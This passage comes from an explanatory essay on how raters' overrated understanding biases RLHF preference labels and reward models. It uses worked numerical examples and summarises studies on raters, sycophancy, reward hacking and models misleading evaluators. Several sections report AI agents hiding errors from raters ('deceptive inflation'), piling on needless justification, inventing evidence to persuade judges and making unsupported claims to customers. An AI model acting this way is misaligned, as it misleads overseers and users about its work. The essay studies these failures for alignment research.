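where positive numbers favour A. Say that A is truly better by 2, while B's length and chemistry vocabulary make it look better by 1, so that the cue difference is −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the perceived difference into the chance that the rater picks A.

| Share the rater can check ($k$) | Perceived difference | Chance of picking the better answer |
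| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |

The rater in the bottom row of the table checks one-fifth of what matters, and that part favours A. They judge the rest by appearance, which favours B. To pick A more often than B on this pair, a rater has to be able to check more than a third of what matters. If B looked better by 3, they would have to be able to check more than 60%.

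In the model, raters average correctness and polish on one scale, which is probably too simple. Some raters may reject an answer once they spot a single error, while others may ignore the results of what little they checked.

### What overrating adds to ignorance

So far, this rater's choices reflect only their lack of understanding. With $k$ at 0.2, they pick A 40% of the time, whether they believe their $k$ is 0.2 or 0.9. Overrating their understanding does harm by affecting what they do about the gaps in it.

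A rater who knows they can check only a fifth of the comparison may skip it, if the interface allows that. Suppose half the raters in a pool have a $k$ of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The better answer wins 60% of the time if everyone labels, and 80% if the weaker half abstains. The developer gets half as many labels, but the lost labels were wrong more often than right. Five raters from the stronger half, voting by majority, choose the better answer 94% of the time. Adding five from the weaker half, with ties settled by a coin flip, cuts that to 75%.

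Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers an answer. If a strong preference counts as two labels and a slight one as one, and the weaker raters correctly mark theirs as slight, the better answer gets 67% of the weight. If they overrate themselves and mark their preferences as strong, that share falls back to 60%. Developers who discard preference strength before training lose this benefit anyway.

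If ten minutes of reading would raise a rater's $k$ from 0.2 to 0.8, it would raise their chance of picking the better answer from 40% to 80%. But a rater who thinks their $k$ is already 0.8 has little reason to do the reading.

Overrating their understanding might also affect which response raters choose. A rater who realised how little they had checked could ignore the headings and vocabulary and judge only by the part they had verified. Their perceived difference would be 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and they would pick A 60% of the time. The rater who overrates their understanding picks A 40% of the time, even though both know the same amount of chemistry.

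Raters sometimes label responses they don't understand for reasons other than overrating their own understanding. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change in the instructions for contractors who rated Google's Gemini model, citing documents that TechCrunch had seen. Contractors could previously skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The new guidance reportedly read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. The note could be useful because it records information that a preference label alone leaves out, but contractors who know their limits still have to produce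 a rating.

Short time limits can also keep raters from checking answers. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, some raters said they were guessing which chatbot answer was better because tasks allowed between 60 seconds and several minutes. One described "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". These raters evidently knew they hadn't checked, so teaching them about the illusion of explanatory depth wouldn't improve their labels, though giving them more time might.

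Removing the option to skip can change the data considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which the spread of answers changed dramatically once people could reply "I don't know". Only people who realise they don't know would choose that reply, though, so it would help more with the Gemini contractors than with the salt rater.

### Why more labels do not cure a shared bias

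Developers often collect several labels for a comparison and take the majority. This works well when each rater is right more often than wrong. The table gives the chance that the majority picks the better answer, assuming raters choose independently.

| Number of raters | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
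| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99% | 85% | 15% |

When each rater is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right even less often. Adding raters gives a more precise measure of what such raters prefer, which is the wrong answer. With the mixed pool (middle column), the majority becomes more accurate as raters are added, but the labels still understate how much better A is, because the votes settle at 60 to 40 however many people vote.

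Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the general version of this argument. They are interested in raters whose judgement shifts under stress, but their formula fits any shift in one direction. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters whose chance of preferring an answer has moved by $\delta$, the overall preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

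where $p_0$ is what it would have been otherwise. In the mixed pool, $p_0$ is 0.8, half the labels come from the weaker raters, and $\delta$ is −0.4, which gives 0.6 again. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula. Errors that point in random directions have an average $\delta$ of zero and fade as labels accumulate, while a shared lean remains.

Raters' errors may also be correlated. People who work for the same vendor, with the same training and guidelines, may misjudge the same pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by $1 + (n-1)\rho$ for groups of $n$ people whose answers correlate at $\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 give about as much precision as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the result less precise but does not change its average bias. If five raters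 always vote alike, the majority is right as often as any one of them. When each rater is right 40% of the time, that is more often than the majority of five independent raters would be right.

Nobody has measured this correlation among feedback raters, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for illustration. They also have no direct evidence that stress shifts preference labels.

A shared bias can also make bad labels look reliable, because it makes raters agree. Suppose B's surface advantage in the salt example were 3 instead of 1. Raters with a $k$ of 0.2 would pick the correct answer 12% of the time, and any two of them would agree 79% of the time. Raters with a $k$ of 0.8 would be right 73% of the time, but any two of them would agree 61% of the time. A developer who removed the raters who disagreed most with their colleagues would remove the knowledgeable ones.

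Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency isn't random in real rating data either. They removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only been adding noise, the averages should have stayed about the same, so this is good evidence that unreliable raters can skew ratings in a particular direction. It doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, and judgements of harm depend on values as well as understanding.

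### Assertive answers and the errors raters miss

The model assumes that raters judge what they haven't checked by how an answer looks. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested something close to this by changing the tone of answers. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use technical or childishly simple language. Online workers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully marked a smaller set themselves as a standard for comparison.

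The table shows the percentage of answers marked as factually wrong, leaving out those in which the model refused to respond.

| Hidden instruction | Marked wrong by online workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Short words, simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Long words, technical terms | 4.4 | 18.6 |

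The researchers found factual errors about eleven times as often as the workers did in the assertive answers, but less than twice as often in the cautious ones. The workers were most suspicious of the cautious answers, which by the researchers' count had the fewest errors. Hosking and colleagues suggest that these answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 answers per row. With samples that small, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that assertive answers really contained more mistakes. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they marked the answers, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased.

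Another result supports the idea that raters fill in what they haven't checked. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. They seem to have judged the facts from their low opinion of the whole answer, though they could have checked them separately.

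Nobody asked the workers how well they thought they understood the subjects, so it is unknown whether they overrated their understanding. They were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for examining two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Some may have skipped the checking because they felt sure, and others because it took time and earned them nothing extra.

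A separate group of workers gave the answers an overall score from 1 to 5, which is closer to a preference label. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. The scores also correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because better answers may sound more assertive. Combined with the missed errors, though, it suggests that an assertive wrong answer has a good chance of outscoring a cautious correct one.

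### When the label comes out right anyway

Overrating does no damage when the surface cues favor the better answer. If A in the salt example had also looked better by 1, raters with a $k$ of 0.2 would have picked it 77% of the time, nearly as often as raters with a $k$ of 0.8 (86%). Having the weaker half abstain would raise the pool's average from 81% to 86% but lose half the labels, which may not be worth it.

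Hosking and colleagues' results for technical language may be an example. Answers with long words had a lower error rate than answers with simple ones (18.6% against 25.0%), so a worker who trusted complicated vocabulary would have done slightly better. With so few answers per row, this difference could be chance. And in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon made explanations more satisfying only when the explanations explained nothing, which is when a reader most needs to be suspicious.

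A rater may also spot the decisive error without understanding the subject. If one answer about ibuprofen advises taking 400 grams instead of 400 milligrams, a rater who can't explain how the drug lowers a fever can still reject that answer. The rater's $k$ for that pair is high because the dose is most of what matters.

A large enough difference in quality can also outweigh the cues. A rater with a $k$ of 0.2, facing a cue difference of −1, will usually choose correctly if the quality difference is more than 4. Many rating tasks involve differences this clear, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. The problem is concentrated in close comparisons between polished answers on subjects the rater half understands, which probably become more common as models improve.

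### Models of what the rater believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of RLHF in which raters see only part of what a model did, form a possibly mistaken belief about the rest, and prefer whatever seems better under that belief. The usual theory assumes that raters judge what the model actually did. In both cases raters choose by a logistic formula like Bradley–Terry, but here the formula uses the value they believe each option has instead of its true value. Training on their choices then favours behaviour that looks good to them.

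In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the second installation fails and the log doesn't show it, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. A rater who assumes the more innocent explanation will prefer the silent log to one with an error in it, and the agent learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for this behavior, in which the agent gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work.

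The opposite mistake also does harm. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. A suspicious rater takes the lack of a message to mean that the agent skipped the installation, so the agent learns to produce the log every time. This is overjustification, in which the agent does worse by the rater's own standards to stop the rater from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

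They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their setting. If what the rater sees depends entirely on what happened, and training produces an agent that is best by the rater's beliefs but not in truth, that agent must show at least one of the two faults compared with a truly best agent that the raters would have ranked lower. The argument is short. For any agent,

$$\text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate} = \text{believed value} - \text{true value}$$

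The trained agent has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the truly best agent, so the right-hand side, believed value minus true value, is larger for the trained agent. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so raters either overestimate the trained agent more or underestimate it less. Overestimating it more is deceptive inflation, and underestimating it less, with a loss of true value, is overjustification. The proof holds even with unlimited comparisons, so more labels wouldn't help here either.

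The result also suggests that making raters less confident is not enough, because raters who stop rewarding hidden errors may become so sceptical that they reward pointless detail. If the salt rater began to doubt every short answer because two sentences might conceal ignorance, they could end up preferring long answers for a new reason.

The raters in this theory lack information, but the salt rater sees both answers in full and still can't judge them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to cover that case. In the extended version, raters score an answer by the features they believe it has, and those beliefs can be wrong even when nothing is hidden. For example, someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

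Their main example concerns code with a security vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rater values working code at 5 and a vulnerability at −10. Working code with a vulnerability is then worth −5, but a rater who misses the vulnerability gives it 5. If the rater's other scores show that working code is worth 5, an algorithm that takes every score at face value will infer that vulnerabilities have a value of 0. An algorithm that is also given what the rater noticed will infer nothing about vulnerabilities, because even a rule that rewards them would fit the scores.

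If the rater notices the vulnerability in a second piece of working code and scores it at −5, the face-value algorithm treats the two pieces as similar and averages their scores of 5 and −5 to 0. It therefore estimates that a vulnerability lowers the score by only 5. The algorithm that has access to the rater's beliefs calculates the correct reduction of 10, and can apply it to the code the rater misjudged.

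This is an appealing way to use flawed ratings, and overconfidence needn't prevent it, because a rater who wrongly believes that some code is safe can still report that belief accurately. But the method also requires knowing which code really contains vulnerabilities, and that is harder to find out. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could stand in for this knowledge, but they didn't test the idea. Lang and colleagues tested their earlier version of the method on four tiny simulated problems. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of the three to luck.

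Raters can also be mistaken about the model they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car turns out to be clumsy, it follows that preference and drives off the cliff.

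To test whether such beliefs affect labels, they showed people a video of a simulated car driving safely, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more careful one. Those who had seen the crashes favored careful driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015, 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The crashes may also have made people value caution more, without changing what they expected of the car.

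This belief is about the car's ability, and most people understand driving well enough, so the study provides little evidence about the illusion of explanatory depth. But Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers people gave with extremely high confidence. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would therefore have kept this bias too.

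## What biased labels do to reward models and trained models

Scattered mistakes in preference labels mostly make a reward model less confident. Mistakes that favour a surface cue can make it score worse answers above better ones, and a language model trained on those scores may then favour the worse answers more strongly than the raters did.

### Labels reversed at random

Besides the experiment with secretly swapped answers, Wu trained reward models on deliberately corrupted preference labels. The labels came from the same public Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 pairs of answers for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. Wu built the reward models on two language models, DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion.

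A standard check on a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer raters preferred. For DeBERTa, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the other, fell much faster. Wu estimates that reversing 16% of labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 33% halves it for Gemma.

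The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If 80% of raters prefer answer A and 30% of the labels are reversed at random, A wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%, of the comparisons. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores shrinks by almost two-thirds, from ln(80/20), about 1.39, to ln(62/38), about 0.49. But A still has the higher score, and accuracy measures only which answer scores higher. On average, random reversals put the wrong answer ahead only when they affect more than half the labels.

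A smaller margin does little harm by itself. If every score shrank by half, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and the last stage of training would behave as if the developer had doubled the penalty $\tau$, which is easy to undo. The harm comes from changes in the ranking. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy, measured as agreement with the original raters, fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right.

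Wu also found that the damaged models rarely became confidently wrong. As the damage increased, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing, but the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence didn't rise.

### Mistakes that share a direction

Unlike random reversals, a bias towards surface cues follows a pattern that the reward model can learn. If length and jargon lead 60% of raters to choose the worse answer, the reward model learns to rank the pair the wrong way round. If this happens on thousands of pairs, the model can also learn a general rule, such as giving extra points for chemical names, and apply it to answers no rater has seen.

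Wu came closer to this case by choosing which labels to reverse. One condition reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers had the closest scores, and another on the 30% whose scores were furthest apart. Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while reversing the furthest pairs left it largely intact. In the first condition, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels, compared with 23% in the second.

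This result is slightly surprising because Bradley–Terry training makes the largest updates on labels to which the model assigned a low probability, which suggests that a reversed label on a clear pair would do the most damage. Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The result matters here because raters who overrate their understanding probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where neither answer is obviously bad. But Wu reversed *every* label on those pairs. Even a rater who always picks the longer answer would get some of them right, because the longer answer is sometimes better. The experiment therefore shows that it matters which pairs are mislabeled, but real raters would probably do less damage on the same pairs.

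Wu also reports that reward models depend more on length when their labels are noisier. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with undamaged labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, which is reasonable evidence that length counts for relatively more as better signals weaken. Wu makes a stronger claim in the main text, that the correlation rises to 0.39 when half the labels are reversed. But 0.39 is a rank correlation, while 0.16 is an ordinary one, and the ordinary correlation at 50% was only 0.15. Labels reversed at random half the time also contain no information about length or anything else, so if the scores still followed length, the model must have picked up that tendency elsewhere, perhaps in its earlier training.

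### Picking answers with a damaged reward model

Wu used best-of-N to test how the damage would affect the answers people receive. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each damaged reward model choose among up to 64 of them. The undamaged reward model then scored the chosen answers.

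With undamaged labels, choosing from 64 answers raised that score by 0.335 over taking one at random. The gain shrank as the labels got worse, and was about zero when half of them were reversed. Yet the scores that each damaged model gave its own choices kept rising as the number of answers grew. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight even if the scores are random numbers. A developer who tracked only the reward model's own scores would see what looked like steady progress in every case.

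The undamaged model is a doubtful standard of quality, though, because it learned from the original raters. If those raters preferred long wrong answers, it will score them highly too, and choosing them will count as success in the experiment. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the original labels were already wrong, since researchers and raters had agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. That estimate looks low, because two people who make mistakes independently and equally often would each have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree at that rate. But some of the disagreements may have been differences in taste rather than mistakes.

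The reward models were also small. Wu notes that commercial ones typically have at least 7 billion parameters and might tolerate more noise, just as Gemma tolerated more than DeBERTa. They might also learn surface cues that are harder to notice.

### How training magnifies a small lean

Training the language model can magnify the raters' bias, as it did with the wrong salt answer, and this may happen even when the bias is very slight. In an illustrative case from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a shared bias moves raters from an even split to preferring one answer 53% of the time. If $\tau$ is 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer would write the favoured one 77% of the time after ideal training. Real training only approximates this.

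Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this reasoning into a theory of when training makes a behaviour more common. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose a model starts out agreeing in a share $p$ of its answers to some prompt. Ideal training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\tau)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

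For example, a user writes, "Salt melts ice because it gives off heat, right?" The model initially agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. With $\tau$ at 0.5, training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. If the model had initially agreed only 2% of the time, the rate would rise to about 5%. Training therefore increases agreement only slightly when the model already knows the answer and sticks to it.

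The reward gap has to come from the labels, and Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. They average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the result is positive.

A few errors that almost everybody catches can outweigh a slight preference for agreement on most pairs and make the average score for agreement negative. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer on nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do on the tenth, where the error is blatant. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, which average to −0.11. The average decides the outcome when training pressure is weak, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with very high scores can still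 dominate.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. Such answers may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The second reason is closer to the illusion of explanatory depth, since a rater who half understands why salt melts ice may side with the user without checking. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

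One study tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. It took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

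Best-of-N selection then made agreement more frequent on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and less frequent on the others. This was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the prompts by the reward model's preferences, although they did the sorting with answers from a different language model. It's more telling that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after full RLHF than before.

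They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the salt example, the right penalty is 0.5, which brings agreement back to 30%. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement. It also requires developers to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and if they depend on raters for this, the correction is subject to the same rater errors it is meant to fix.

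### How a useful cue stops working

The same mathematics applies to jargon, length and any other surface cue, and it shows how training makes such cues less reliable.

A hypothetical model gives three kinds of answer to chemistry questions. Of its answers, 39% are plain and wrong, 60% are correct and reasonably well written, and 1% are wrong but spectacular, with made-up measurements and a confident chain of causes. Raters who can't check the chemistry teach the reward model to score these at 0, 1 and 3. The reward model is quite good at the start, because its scores correlate with correctness at 0.84. The table shows what ideal training does as the penalty $\tau$ gets smaller.

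| Penalty ($\tau$) | Plain and wrong | Correct | Spectacular and wrong | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39% | 60% | 1% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 18% | 73% | 9% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 50% | 46% | 1.87 |
| 0.25 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 2.96 |

A little training helps, because most high-scoring answers are correct. More training shifts the model toward the rare answers that score highest for the wrong reason. At $\tau = 0.5$ the model is less accurate than when it started, and the correlation between score and correctness has fallen from 0.84 to −0.82, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The raters may have labeled nearly every answer they saw correctly, since only one in a hundred was of the spectacular kind.

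In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with what the developer wants across the starting model's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when training on that proxy makes the model worse by the developer's true standard. In their traffic simulation, for example, the average speed of cars is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. They found that such correlations broke down under training in four realistic settings, including RLHF.

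Their definition also explains why penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point works. They prove that a large enough penalty guarantees some improvement by the true standard, and that a proxy with a weaker correlation needs a larger one. A developer whose raters judge mostly by surface cues should therefore use a larger penalty. But choosing the right penalty requires knowing how good the labels are, which is hard to find out when raters overrate their own understanding.

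Laidlaw and colleagues also propose replacing the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises a policy much more heavily for making rare behaviour common. It would heavily penalise the kind of answer in the table that went from 1% to 46%. In their experiments, it generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty.

### Did ordinary training teach models to mislead people?

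*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to observe these effects in human judges. The team trained language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which model had written them.

In one task, the model answered questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two different rewards: a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python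 experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The reward checked only whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

RLHF increased the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points in all three settings, but the share that were correct barely rose. The table gives the false acceptance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the share of all judgements that were mistaken.

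| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All mistakes before | All mistakes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. They didn't get lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

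The written arguments suggest how the trained model persuaded evaluators. Both it and the earlier version invented evidence, but the earlier version often produced nonsense or accidentally argued for the other answer, while the trained model stayed consistent and added plausible statistics. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier version's program was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the full set and failed the evaluator's first test.

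People also became more confident in their mistakes. After the model was trained, they marked more wrong reading answers as correct with 100% confidence, and more wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as real probabilities, because the payment scheme wasn't a proper scoring rule, which would pay people best for reporting their true confidence. On the programming task, a judgement made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one made with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea could therefore expect $5 for claiming full confidence and $3 for claiming 75%. On the reading task, pay didn't depend on stated confidence. The scheme was the same before and after training, so the increase in confident mistakes is still meaningful, even though the confidence levels themselves mean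 little.

### The flaws in the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this work. When they reran the reading task with the general reward, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published model had answered B to 88.5% of questions even before RLHF.

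They traced this to the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. The reward model had even less information, because it saw the question, the two options and the argument but none of the story. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained could determine which answer was right, so training could improve only how the arguments sounded. On the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

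Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the full stories, a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. With the information available, the model apparently learned to increase its reward by answering correctly.

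Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text either. An appendix to the original paper does show that the task-specific reward model's inputs left out the story. But the critics are right on this point, because the paper presents its setup as standard practice, and a developer who noticed that the model wasn't given the text it was answering questions about would normally fix it.

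Their experiment doesn't fully support their explanation, though. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They count this as the end of reward hacking, but it also means the missing text alone didn't cause the decline in accuracy under the original setup. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still close to what Wen and colleagues described, which was more approval without more correct answers.

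They also tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept a larger share of the improved model's remaining mistakes. Even if they did, they might accept fewer mistakes in total. Suppose false acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as before, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, the number of wrong ones would fall from 51 to 28, and people would accept about 20 of them instead of 24.

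The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, but the critique undermines the claim that *ordinary* RLHF causes this, at least for the reading task. The programming result is less affected because most of the problems were complete. However, it depends on ten evaluators, and its reward was a rule that Wen and colleagues wrote to imitate careless testing.

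The experiment is still useful as an extreme case. A reward model that has never seen the story resembles a rater who can't check anything and judges entirely by how an answer sounds, and training against it produced arguments that fooled people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less. But three minutes is much too short to read 5,000 tokens properly, so evaluators may have accepted wrong answers because they ran out of time, not because they overrated their own understanding.

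### Models that had the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that could see a table of the relevant product features, so missing information can't explain their results. The customer saw only a list of items and had to ask the assistant about them. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer found out more about the purchase. A larger language model played the customer during training, so the labels weren't human, but 200 people then tried the assistants.

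| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, their satisfaction right after the conversation had no detectable relation to the value of the purchase. These shoppers could not check the claims, so the experiment is closest to cases where raters see too little, as with Lang and colleagues' software logs.

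*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up paper by the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often one of these assistants claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted when its table didn't support the claim. Where the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 12% before training on immediate ratings to 68% afterwards. Where the table gave no information, it rose from 21% to 85%. Another language model classified the claims, which leaves some room for error, but not enough to explain changes of that size. The researchers also estimated what the assistant treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the products. By that measure, it had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become much more confused about them.

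## How to detect overrated understanding in a pool of raters

A developer can't tell from preference labels whether raters overrate their understanding, so the developer has to give them an extra task. The easiest tests to run check only whether each rater is self-consistent, and a rater who is confidently wrong will usually pass them. Better tests require answers with faults the developer already knows, or questions about the subject.

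### Asking the same question twice

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests of whether a response reflects a real preference.

| Test | What the rater does | What inconsistency suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | Rates the same item on two occasions | No real preference |
| Framing | Rates items that mean the same but use different words | A preference made up on the spot |
| Order | Compares the same two answers with their positions swapped | Careless shortcuts |
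| Cross-item | Rates several items that involve the same value | No settled position |

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, which they illustrate with people who scored the same AI answer more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They call this a non-attitude, because there is hardly anything to prefer. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This is a constructed preference, because the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which is a measurement artifact, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time. The last type is a genuine preference, which may still be forming.

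Of 44 cases in which a score moved by at least 15 points, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. These proportions apply only to ratings that had already proved unstable.

The rater who believes salt melts ice by releasing heat would count as having a genuine preference, the type that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using as a training signal. They warn that consistency is "necessary but not sufficient", but their example is a rater who interprets "helpful" in an unusual way, not one who is wrong about chemistry.

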